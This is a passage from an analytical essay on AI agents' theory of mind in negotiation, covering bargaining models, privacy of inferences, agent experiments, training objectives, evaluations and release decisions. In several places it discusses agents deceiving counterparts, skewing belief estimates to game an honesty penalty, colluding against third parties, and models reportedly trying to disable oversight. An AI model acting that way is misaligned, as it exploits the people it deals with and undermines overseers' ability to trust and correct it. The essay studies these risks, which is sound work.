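where $p$ is the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, $L$ is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and $c$ is the cost of asking, and to assume that the answer will settle the matter. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure which train seat its user would like, a wrong seat would cost him the equivalent of 2, and a question would cost him 0.5. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2, so it should guess. If it is 98% sure that he wants it to send a resignation letter, and sending one by mistake would cost him 10,000, the expected loss is 200, so it should ask. A better model of the user saves him many small questions, but it has to be extremely reliable before it can replace the important ones.

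Communication can be a burden. Most players in the simulated kitchen found messages a nuisance, and guiding questions nearly doubled the time people spent practising with an AI tutor. But neither experiment compared an assistant that asks with one that guesses, so the results give only a rough idea of when a question is worth the interruption.

A question also reveals something about the asker. If a buyer asks the seller whether he has to move by September, the seller learns that she suspects it and may prepare a story. If he has a reason to lie, she needs other evidence to check his answer.

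The manager could check openly, by announcing that he will compare one request in five with the project's logs and cut the time of anyone who exaggerated. The engineer who wants 10 extra hours can gain at most the equivalent of 10 hours by exaggerating. If the penalty takes more than 50 hours from her, she would lose more than 10 hours per exaggerated request on average, so she does better to tell the truth. He can then believe an exact figure from her, and she knows what he will look at and why.

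Constant observation may even work against the observer, because people change what they do when they know someone is watching. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) proves that in simple signalling games where the receiver has two actions, a receiver who can choose in advance how much to observe does as well as one who can commit in advance to how it will respond. Seeing less can help because it gives the other side less reason to distort its behaviour. The fruit seller might have learned more about his customers if they had known he saw only part of what they did.

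### Consent, correction and contesting a conclusion

A person who is asked a question knows what the asker wants to learn. She can refuse to answer, though her silence may count against her, and she can correct a misunderstanding during the conversation. If someone covertly infers the answer instead, she may never find out that they have drawn a conclusion about her.

To study how people react to seeing such conclusions, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that analysed the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users and showed them what a language model could infer about their goals, habits, relationships and personality. The participants rated 215 of these inferences and considered 77% accurate. They were mostly comfortable with the inferences, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. They were least comfortable when an inference was both intrusive and surprising, and they often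 objected more to how the system could have made an inference than to the inference itself.

People wanted different remedies for different problems. Some inferences were wrong. In one case, the system treated a detail from a job advertisement as a fact about the person who pasted it in. In another, it inferred a lasting habit from a single request. People can correct these errors only if they can see what the inference was based on, so the tool linked each inference to the messages behind it. Other inferences were accurate but exposed something the person wanted to keep private, such as an unpublished research idea. Correction doesn't help with these inferences, and people wanted to limit who could use them.

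Participants' comfort depended heavily on who received the information. On a scale from 1 to 5, average comfort was 3.75 when ChatGPT's provider used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when other companies' tools used it to act for the person. One participant explained that he had accepted the first use in exchange for a useful service, but had made no such agreement with advertisers. The sample was small and unusually familiar with AI, and the inferences came from the researchers' tool, so they may differ from those ChatGPT's provider makes.

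Asking people to approve every inference would restore their control but, as Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge, could become unmanageable. Defaults might reduce the work. For example, a system could keep inferences about relationships private unless the user agrees to share them, since people were most protective of these. It could also delete conclusions drawn for one task when that task is finished.

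Because of unravelling, the right to correct an inference also leaves the people who were correctly identified more exposed. Suppose a company infers that 100 people have a certain illness, and is right about 60 of them. If it lets them correct the record and 32 of the 40 healthy people do so, 68 remain on the list, of whom 60 are ill. The inference is now right for 88% of the people listed, up from 60%. The corrections help the healthy people who make them, but only a limit on how the company uses the list would protect those who are ill.

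## When one side models the other better

A company that can infer which of its customers are ill usually knows far more about them than they know about it. Customers might be able to protect themselves if they could infer as much about the company. Dafoe and colleagues similarly hope that gains in cooperative skill will do more good than harm if many people share in them.

### Why equal gains might cancel

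Dafoe and colleagues argue that if research on cooperation also makes both sides better at coercion, the gains in coercion will largely cancel out, just as two chess players who both train will win about as often against each other as before. Gains in cooperative skill, however, add up and may reinforce each other. People benefit when their partners become better at cooperating, so they have a reason to help their partners learn.

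Chess ratings make the comparison more exact. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is $d$ points above her opponent's can expect to score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who is 200 points ahead expects 0.76. If she and her opponent both train and gain 300 points, she still expects 0.76. If only she trains and gains another 200 points, she expects 0.91. So equal training does cancel, but it also preserves any advantage that one player already had, and both players have spent time on it.

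Dafoe and colleagues say that their argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. They think that gains in destructive power will also often cancel out through deterrence, noting that leaders with nuclear weapons have been much less aggressive towards each other. But deterrence has to make war much rarer to make up for much greater destruction. Suppose two countries go to war once every ten years on average and lose 10 each time, or 1 per year. New weapons raise the loss per war to 1,000. If deterrence makes war ten times rarer, the average loss is still 10 per year. War would have to become a hundred times rarer to bring the average back to 1.

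It would also take a very long time to find out whether this had happened. If the chance of war were 1% a year, there would still be a 45% chance of eighty years without one.

### One seller and one buyer

To see whether gains in theory of mind cancel out, suppose a woman is selling a used bicycle. She will take any price if she would otherwise throw it away, but at least 40 if a neighbour has already offered her that much. The buyer will pay up to 100 if he needs the bicycle to get to work, and up to 60 if he only wants it for weekends. All these cases are equally likely. A coin toss decides whether the buyer or the seller names a price, and the other can only accept or refuse. Both care only about money, and "modeling" the other side means knowing exactly which prices they would accept.

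| Who models the other | What happens | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Whoever names the price has to guess, and a quarter of deals fail | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| Only the seller | She takes everything when she names the price, and he has to guess when he does | 35 | 22.5 | 57.5 |
| Only the buyer | The same with the roles reversed | 22.5 | 35 | 57.5 |
| Both | Whoever names the price takes everything, and no deal fails | 30 | 30 | 60 |

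Deals fail in the first row because people who have to guess are sometimes greedy. For example, a seller who needs at least 40 could ask 60, which always succeeds and gains her 20. She does better on average by asking 100, which gains her 60 but succeeds only half the time.

The table shows the pattern Dafoe and colleagues hope for. If only the seller can model the other, the seller gains 7.5 and the buyer loses 5. If both can, these transfers cancel, and each is 2.5 better off than at the start because they no longer miss worthwhile deals.

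### When the gains do not cancel

The result changes if modeling costs money. In this example, modeling is worth 7.5 to each party, whether or not the other does it. If it costs 5, both will buy it, and each will end up with 25, which is 2.5 less than if neither had. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both would be better off if they could agree not to model each other.

A large company can also spread the cost of a model over many customers. If a chain of shops spends 50,000 on a model of its customers and sells 10,000 bicycles, the model costs 5 per sale, so it is worth buying. For a customer who buys one bicycle, an equally good model of the shop is worth buying only if it costs less than 7.5.

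The result also depends on the coin toss that decides who makes the offer. In most shops, only the seller names a price. If neither side models the other, she then gains 45 on average and the buyer gains 10. If both do, she gains 60 and he gains nothing, because he can't make an offer and so can't use his knowledge of her lowest price. Modeling still raises the total from 55 to 60. A broad increase in theory of mind can therefore raise joint gains while leaving one side with nothing.

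The ability also won't necessarily spread by itself. A seller who can model the buyer gains 35 if he can't model her but only 30 if he can, so she has no reason to teach him. People benefit when their partners get better at skills that create value, but this is much less true of skills that also determine who gets that value.

In other games, when both sides get equally better at modeling each other, both end up worse off, even if the improvement takes no extra resources. In a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each extra step of reasoning by both players lowered both their scores.

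The argument is weakest when one side is a person. AI systems may improve a great deal in a few years, but people's theory of mind probably won't. If a program sells to a person who bargains alone, progress in AI moves the pair from the first row of the table to the second, and the buyer has no gain of his own to offset his loss. He can still refuse or go to another shop, so he is best protected when several sellers compete for his business.

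### Stronger agents against weaker ones

Several recent experiments have had stronger and weaker language models bargain with each other. None varied theory of mind alone, so they show what a user loses by having a worse agent overall, but that loss is not necessarily due to the agent being worse at modeling the other side.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models buy and sell 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. To measure how much a weaker agent loses, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 cases that ended in a deal in every pairing. When one of three weaker models bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid 1 to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid buying from itself. When a weaker model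 sold to DeepSeek-R1, it received 7 to 14% less.

Those percentages are of the price, so the effect on profit can be much greater. If a product costs the seller 80 and normally sells for 100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from 20 to 6. In the wider tournament, the choice of seller affected the average discount more than the choice of buyer did. Changing the buyer moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

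Some of the failures were basic. The instructions told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked. Some sellers then aimed for that figure even when it was above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. The small model Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in about 12% of cases. A simple program that hides the budget from the agent and blocks payments above it could prevent both mistakes without giving the agent any theory of mind. These were simulations without human users, and the weak models were already old in 2025, so the exact losses are a poor guide to how agents perform now.

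Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and nobody could intervene after that. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

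In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when the seller's agent used Opus and $38 when it used Haiku. Anthropic notes that the agents chose which deals to make, so the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

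The employees with worse agents mostly did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents got an average rating of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents got 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

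The survey was too small to rule out a modest difference, and deals that are unfair in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. But the employees saw the results of all four runs side by side, without knowing which model had represented them. An ordinary customer would see only one result, so they would probably find it even harder to tell that a better agent would have got a better price.

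A stronger negotiator can take a larger share of the gains without losing deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five leading models that did not know each other's reservation values. The best model took the largest share of the gains and also closed the most deals. It opened far above its cost and then made measured concessions. A seller using this strategy can get a high price from a buyer who values the item highly and still reach a deal with one who doesn't, without having to work out beforehand which kind of buyer it is facing.

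As a buyer, the most accommodating model got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. If such agents lose their users money, developers have a reason to make them tougher. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, also identifies clear financial incentives to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit.

A generally better model does not always get the larger share either. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains from a GPT-5.2 seller, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2% from the same seller. But when the strongest models from different companies negotiated with each other, Alibaba's highly capable model kept only 27% as a seller, while Google's got 67% as a buyer. How a company has trained its model to behave may therefore matter as much as the model's capability.

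The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-level models and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking the profit before a weak agent signs a contract.

### Unequal access, and reasoning that people cannot follow

Street's worry about unequal access concerns people who have no AI assistant at all. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways in which people's access can differ: whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. More capable models usually cost more, so people who can pay more get better agents. A landlord who can afford a hundred agents could also negotiate with a hundred possible tenants at once and choose the best offer, while each tenant has time for only a few flats.

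Sharp and colleagues add that people with few other resources are likely to depend on their agents most. If a cheap agent makes a bad deal, a user who can't afford a lawyer to review it may have to accept it.

Street was also concerned that people might be unable to follow a machine's reasoning about nested beliefs. The sentence "She thinks that he expects her to believe that he doubts that she knows that he wants to sell by September" contains six orders of intentionality, one more than the limit Street gives for most people. That limit, which corresponds to fourth-order theory of mind, is uncertain because people in another experiment managed more.

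Being able to follow such a sentence also doesn't mean that a person would gain from reasoning that deeply. In a 2022 experiment by de Weerd and colleagues, going from third- to fourth-order theory of mind brought no further benefit. That is the step from four to five orders of intentionality on Street's count, though Street cites the group's negotiation simulations as evidence that deeper reasoning wins up to five orders. Fourth-order reasoning hardly helped the shopper in the fruit game either. In these games, greater depth stopped helping within the range that most people can manage. A machine's advantage over people may therefore come more from using moderately deep reasoning consistently, with thousands of customers, than from reasoning more deeply than anyone can follow.

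People may still be unable to check an agent's reasoning, especially if it relies on things nobody has said. Street gives the example of an AI system that settles disputes in a group by inferring what each member thinks and feels. If nobody has stated or recorded these thoughts, it is hard to judge whether the system has helped the group. When an agent buys something common, its user can at least compare the price with what others have paid. Divorce settlements are much harder to compare because no two are quite alike.

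### Agents for people who bargain badly

Bargaining is already unequal without AI. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which experienced people captured more of the gains. Many buyers could share the cost of one good agent, just as the chain of shops spreads the cost of its model over many sales. With such an agent, the buyer in the bicycle example would gain 30 instead of 22.5 when facing a seller who models him. Sharp and colleagues suggest that widely available agents could compare prices, warn people of deceptive offers and negotiate for them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. It leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than today's inequality.

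For this to work, a cheap agent has to do better than its user would alone. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, weak buyer agents paid only slightly more than strong ones, which is encouraging. But no people bargained in it, so it can't show whether a poor negotiator would gain by using a weak agent.

Users also have to be able to tell an agent what to do. In an experiment in *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026), people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated the price of a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 for the car elsewhere, and the buyer could get a similar one for $22,000. Participants earned more if their agents did well, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked. Results still varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same deal themselves, and better models made little difference.

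Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. When agents negotiated for people, gender and personality sometimes had the opposite effect from the one they have when people negotiate with each other. So agents might help some people who now bargain badly and put others at a disadvantage for the first time.

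Anthropic, by contrast, found that employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell significantly more or buy at lower prices. Their items sold for about $6 more, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Their instructions may have made little difference because Claude had interviewed them, so nobody had to write a whole strategy. If so, developers could make machine fluency matter less by having agents ask good questions. But people who work for an AI company are probably unusually good at telling an AI system what they want.

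A short interview can also miss something important. One employee's agent judged his taste in snowboards very well, but it evidently didn't know he already owned the exact model it bought him.

Websites also have to let people's agents in. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that users should ordinarily be entitled to use online services through agents they have authorised, and that platforms should have to justify any restrictions by pointing to concrete or reasonably expected harms. Otherwise, a shop could use an agent to study its customers while blocking the customers' agents.

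The same paper mentions proposals to provide everyone with a basic agent, or to match agents with others of similar ability. Matching would protect the user of a weak agent from sellers with the strongest agents, but it might cut that user off from the shops with the best prices. A good enough basic agent would avoid this problem. In Anthropic's survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like theirs, so a service that charged for one could leave many people without it.

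Finally, the agent has to act in its user's interest. To bargain well for a buyer, it needs to know the most he would pay, which the seller would also like to know. If the company that runs the agent earns a commission from sellers, it has a reason to let the price rise towards that limit, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that the buyer might not notice.

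## Choosing what to build, measure and release

Developers who want an agent to use its understanding of people to help rather than exploit them can change its goals, how they test it, what it may do with its inferences, or who can use it. They could also try to remove its ability to model people.

### Training the disposition along with the ability

The simplest way to make an agent care about the other side is to add the other side's payoff to its objective:

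$$U_A = R_A + \lambda R_B$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two sides' payoffs, and $\lambda$ is how much agent A cares about B's payoff relative to its own. When the two laboratories divided time on machines X and Y, laboratory A took most of Y once it knew how little B would settle for, although all the time on Y was worth only 20 points to A and 80 to B. With the extra term, A leaves Y to B if $80\lambda > 20$, that is, if A cares about B's payoff more than a quarter as much as its own. Each laboratory then gets 80 points.

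The extra term does much less to limit how much A charges B. If the laboratories can pay each other, A can leave Y to B and charge the equivalent of 50 points for it. Each point B pays is a point A gains, so as long as $\lambda$ is below 1, A will still charge as much as B will accept. A developer who wants a fair division needs a different objective, such as the product of the two sides' gains.

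Another option is to penalise an agent when its signals make the other side less confident of the truth. This would catch true but misleading statements, which a ban on false statements would miss. The teacher who showed her pupil 4, 8 and 12 said nothing false, but she lowered his belief in the true rule from 1/2 to 1/9. The penalty would miss a seller who conceals a fault that the buyer never thought about, because the buyer's belief doesn't change. It would also miss exploitation that involves no deception. The penalty also depends on an estimate of what the other side believes, so the agent might learn to skew the estimate instead of becoming honest.

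There is some evidence that changing the objective works. When researchers changed the rewards of the small language model that had learned to exploit its opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to cooperate instead. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested different dispositions in combination with different ways of reasoning. Two agents had up to five rounds to agree how to divide $10, and got nothing if they failed. A prompt told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. The agents reasoned about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, about the other agent's, about both, step by step, or not at all. Each of six models played ten games in each of 45 conditions, for a total of 2,700 games.

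Agents usually opened as prompted. Greedy agents opened with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, fair agents with a fair one in 848 of 900, and selfless agents with a generous one in 740 of 899. Two fair agents always reached a deal, nearly always on the first offer, while two greedy agents reached a deal in 93.7% of games. But greedy proposers kept only 60 to 64% of the money on average, less than the 70% or more that the researchers expected of greedy people. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training the models to be cooperative made them less greedy, though they had no models without such training to compare.

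The effect of theory of mind is less clear. Compared with proposers who reasoned step by step, those who reasoned about the other agent came 0.16 closer to the share expected of their type (the unit appears to be dollars), but those who didn't reason at all came 0.14 closer. Responders did benefit from reasoning about both sides, accepting offers 0.25 closer to the expected share. When the researchers accounted for dependence between the games, most of the effects of reasoning disappeared, while the effects of disposition largely remained.

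The researchers also counted it as a success when a greedy agent behaved greedily, so even a reliable improvement would only have shown that theory of mind helps an agent play its assigned role. They deliberately left out deception, and they set dispositions by prompt rather than by training, so whoever writes the prompt can choose a greedy agent instead of a fair one.

Training can change at least one tendency without an obvious loss of ability. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, found that safety training made three small models less inclined to claim minds of their own but left their scores on theory-of-mind tests statistically unchanged. Claiming to be conscious is very different from deceiving a customer, though, so the result may not apply to deception. As a side effect of the training, the models also attributed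 less of a mind to animals than people do. Training against deception might similarly discourage harmless forms of it, such as bluffing in a card game.

A more basic problem is that prompting and training for cooperation both depend on well-meaning users or developers, as *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A company that makes more money from a tough negotiator has little reason to train a considerate one.

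### Measuring how a system uses the ability

Developers also need to find out whether such training has worked, and a test of social skill may not tell them. The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues lists cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion side by side as social skills, though it says that the last two could count as harmful, depending on the context. It calls for one overall score for each of ten faculties, including social cognition. Suppose that someone calculated this score by averaging the four skills:

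| | Cooperation | Negotiation | Deception | Persuasion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 90 | 70 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| System 2 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

The two systems get the same score, although most people would much rather deal with the first. A more sophisticated formula would have the same problem as long as skill at deception raised the score. It makes sense for the framework to include deception, because it compares machines with people, who can also deceive. But a company that trained its system for a higher social score could achieve it by making the system better at deceiving people.

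In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) argue that safety tests should measure theory of mind itself, because some models have deceived people or tried to disable oversight. They found that a series of open models had improved at reading comprehension without a comparable improvement in theory of mind. Theory of mind tests can warn developers about what a system might be able to do, but developers need other tests to find out what it does.

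The two laboratories show what separate scores would add. Here are four ways in which A might behave:

| What A does | A's points | B's points | Total | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides each machine's time equally | 50 | 50 | 100 | Yes |
| Trades on the basis of B's priorities | 80 | 80 | 160 | Yes |
| Also uses B's reservation value | 92.5 | 30 | 122.5 | Yes |
| Falsely claims to value both machines equally | 84.6 | 61.5 | about 146 | No |

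A test that counted only A's points would favour the agent that leaves B with the least. The combined total ranks the best agent first, but it also ranks the liar above the agent that divides everything equally, so honesty needs its own score. Exploitation also needs its own score, and one way to measure it is by how much B loses when A learns more about B. Here B gets 80 when A knows only B's priorities and 30 when A also knows B's reservation value, a loss of 50.

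It also matters whose welfare the total includes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course warns that there is no clear technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. Suppose two photographers have equally good pictures to sell to the magazine. If they compete, the price falls to almost nothing, and the magazine gains 50 on average. If their agents agree to charge 50, the photographers together gain 25 and the magazine 12.5. A test that measured only the photographers' gains would count this as successful cooperation, although the total for all three parties has fallen from 50 to 37.5.

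Ranking contest entries by a single score has already caused problems. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contest that used Melting Pot, a collection of simulated environments in which the tested agents meet other, pre-programmed players. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final phase used 51 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen. An entry's score was the average reward of its own agents and did not include the other players' rewards, so an entry could gain by exploiting them.

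To find out what the entries were good at, Tešić and colleagues labelled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it demanded and worked backwards from the results. In its simplest form, their method assumes that

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{demand})}}$$

An entry whose ability matches the demand succeeds half the time. If an entry does well only where the demand is low, the method estimates its cooperative ability as low, even if its average score is high.

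Some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating than higher-scoring ones, and the top entries tended to do well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation. The winner reportedly used rules written by hand for particular environments. An entry that cooperates poorly can still get the higher average. If two thirds of the scenarios need no cooperation, an entry that scores 0.9 in those and 0.3 in the others averages 0.7, and beats one that scores 0.6 everywhere. However, ability profiles depend on how the scenarios are labeled, and Tešić and colleagues think the labels need improvement. The profiles also measure only ability, so a high score for cooperation does not mean that an agent will cooperate when it could gain by cheating.

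The Concordia contest of 2024 applied this kind of test to language models, using social dilemmas described in words. Tewolde and colleagues have since tested six recent models in four such dilemmas. When the games were played only once and without added rules, all six models defected throughout. The researchers then added rules that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects must give the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator now brings $3 - 2 = 1$ instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings $0 + 2 = 2$ instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

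Contracts and mediators, to whom players can hand over their decisions, worked best in the experiments. Repeating the game worked much less well when players kept meeting new partners. Cooperation became more common when the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models spread. The models justified most of their decisions at least partly by self-interest. The same model can therefore look selfish or cooperative, and its cooperation score depends as much on the rules as on the model. The results are also encouraging, because good rules can produce cooperation even between agents whose developers haven't tried to make them kind.

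### Limiting what an agent may infer, keep or act on

Yadav and colleagues recommend guardrails and policies to limit the use of theory-of-mind reasoning in high-risk settings, such as financial decisions and personal persuasion. Developers could try to stop an agent from making, storing, or acting on certain inferences.

Preventing a system from inferring what people believe is probably the hardest option, because ordinary text contains too many clues to list. It would also make the system less helpful in some cases. For example, a financial assistant that isn't allowed to consider a customer's beliefs couldn't notice that he thinks his interest rate is fixed when it is about to rise.

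An agent that stores only rough conclusions may keep much of the benefit. The photographer and the magazine both gained when she knew only which half of the range the magazine's value was in, so a developer could let a pricing agent store which half it is and delete the exact estimate. But the developer has to choose the right level of detail, since the magazine was already worse off when she knew which quarter its value was in.

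Limits on what an agent acts on are easier to test. Suppose A's agent is allowed to use B's priorities but not B's reservation value. The developer could give the agent two versions of the same correspondence, one of which also mentions that B has a poor outside offer. If the agent demands more after reading that version, it has broken the limit. The developer doesn't need to look inside the model to run this test. However, the test covers only the clues the developer thought of, and an agent might infer the same information from how quickly B replies.

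### Removing or suppressing the ability

In the survey, Nguyen suggests three techniques that might reduce the risks of theory of mind while keeping its benefits. Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge or skills. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activations as it runs, and latent adversarial training disturbs those activations during training so that the model learns to behave well anyway. Nguyen does not test any of them for this purpose.

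An experiment by Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, gives some idea of what could go wrong. They looked for the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that most affected its answers to theory-of-mind questions, leaving out those that mattered most for language in general. They then replaced the selected parameters with an average value. Changing as few as one in 100,000 parameters lowered the average score of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, from 61.7% to 49.0%. On questions about someone misled by a container's label, its score fell from 66% to 32%. Changing parameters at random had no such effect.

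But most of the models also got worse at a general test of knowledge and understanding, and many became less accurate at repeating text. The parameters affect how a model tracks the positions of words. So the researchers had damaged something that a model needs to follow any story, including one about beliefs, rather than a separate component for understanding minds.

The results also varied between models. A version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions did worse on average after the change, but its score on the misleading labels rose from 87.5% to 96%. Jamba, which has a different design, improved slightly overall. For each model, Wu and colleagues reported the change that most damaged its theory of mind, so the typical effect was probably smaller.

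They didn't measure cooperation or deception, so we have to infer from other work what a model would lose. An agent without theory of mind could still follow conventions, play tit-for-tat and conceal a car's fault out of habit, but it would have more trouble cooperating with an unfamiliar partner. Removing the ability might therefore do more damage to cooperation than to deception, at least in familiar situations.

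### Delaying publication

Researchers can temporarily withhold an ability they can't make safe. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course advises caution in doubtful cases but gives no rule for when to withhold a result. A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense.

Suppose a new method has a 90% chance of doing 20 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Publishing it immediately has a positive expected value, $0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 100 = 8$ units, but testing it first can do better. Suppose a year of testing would show whether the method is harmful, and the delay would reduce the good from 20 units to 18. Publishing only if the method turns out to be safe then has an expected value of $0.9 \times 18 = 16.2$ units. Even if the tests missed half of the harmful cases, the expected value would be $16.2 - 0.05 \times 100 = 11.2$ units.

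If they waited a year without testing anything and then published, they could expect only 6.2. A delay is useful because of what people do with the time, such as running tests or building warning systems for buyers.

Delaying publication achieves little if someone else is about to publish the same method, and it can do harm if the people who withhold the method keep using it. In the game of Chicken, the ability to predict the other driver was worth more when it was secret. Similarly, a company that withheld a bargaining method for safety reasons but used it on its own customers would make it harder for those customers to defend themselves.

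### Decisions in a single project

Suppose a university group wants to train a language model to infer the other side's priorities in negotiations, hoping for more deals like the one that gives each laboratory 80 points.

The group first has to choose a training task. If the agents bargain over a single price, they have no priorities to trade, and the most useful thing to learn is the other side's reservation value. A task with several issues is better because it rewards the agent for finding trades. But if the reward is only the agent's own points, the agent can still go from 80 to 92.5 by also learning B's reservation value. If the objective also counts B's points, weighted by $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent would value the first deal at $80 + 40 = 120$ and the second at $92.5 + 15 = 107.5$, so it would no longer have a reason to take advantage of B.

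The model may still get better at guessing reservation values, since similar clues can reveal both. The group can check by testing both abilities before and after training. These figures are made up:

| Correct guesses about | Before training | After training, good case | After training, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Reservation values | 40% | 42% | 70% |

In the good case, the project has mainly advanced the ability that creates joint gains, a modest example of differential progress. In the bad case, it has also produced a better tool for extracting surplus. The kinder objective would then protect people only as long as nobody changed it, and anyone with the model's parameters could retrain the model with a different reward.

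Removing the model's ability to infer priorities would defeat the purpose of the project, but the group could limit how the agent uses what it infers. For example, the agent might be allowed to act only on inferences it has disclosed to the other side. It could tell B that Y seems to matter more to B than X, and ask whether this is right. B would probably be happy to confirm it, because both sides gain from the trade. To use B's reservation value, the agent would have to say that it thinks B would accept 30, and B could object or leave. The rule would be a small burden on an agent looking for a trade and a much larger one on an agent trying to exploit someone. However, it would be hard to enforce, because an agent could act on a guess without disclosing it.

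What to release depends on the test results. In the good case, the group could reasonably publish everything. In the bad case, it could publish its tests and findings but keep the model's parameters secret, and let mediators who work for both sides use the model through a service the group controls. The group could then keep the objective fixed and cut off anyone who misused the model. But if general-purpose models that anyone can download already guess reservation values correctly 70% of the time, keeping the parameters secret would protect hardly anyone. The tests would still be worth publishing, since buyers and regulators could use them on the models that companies already sell.
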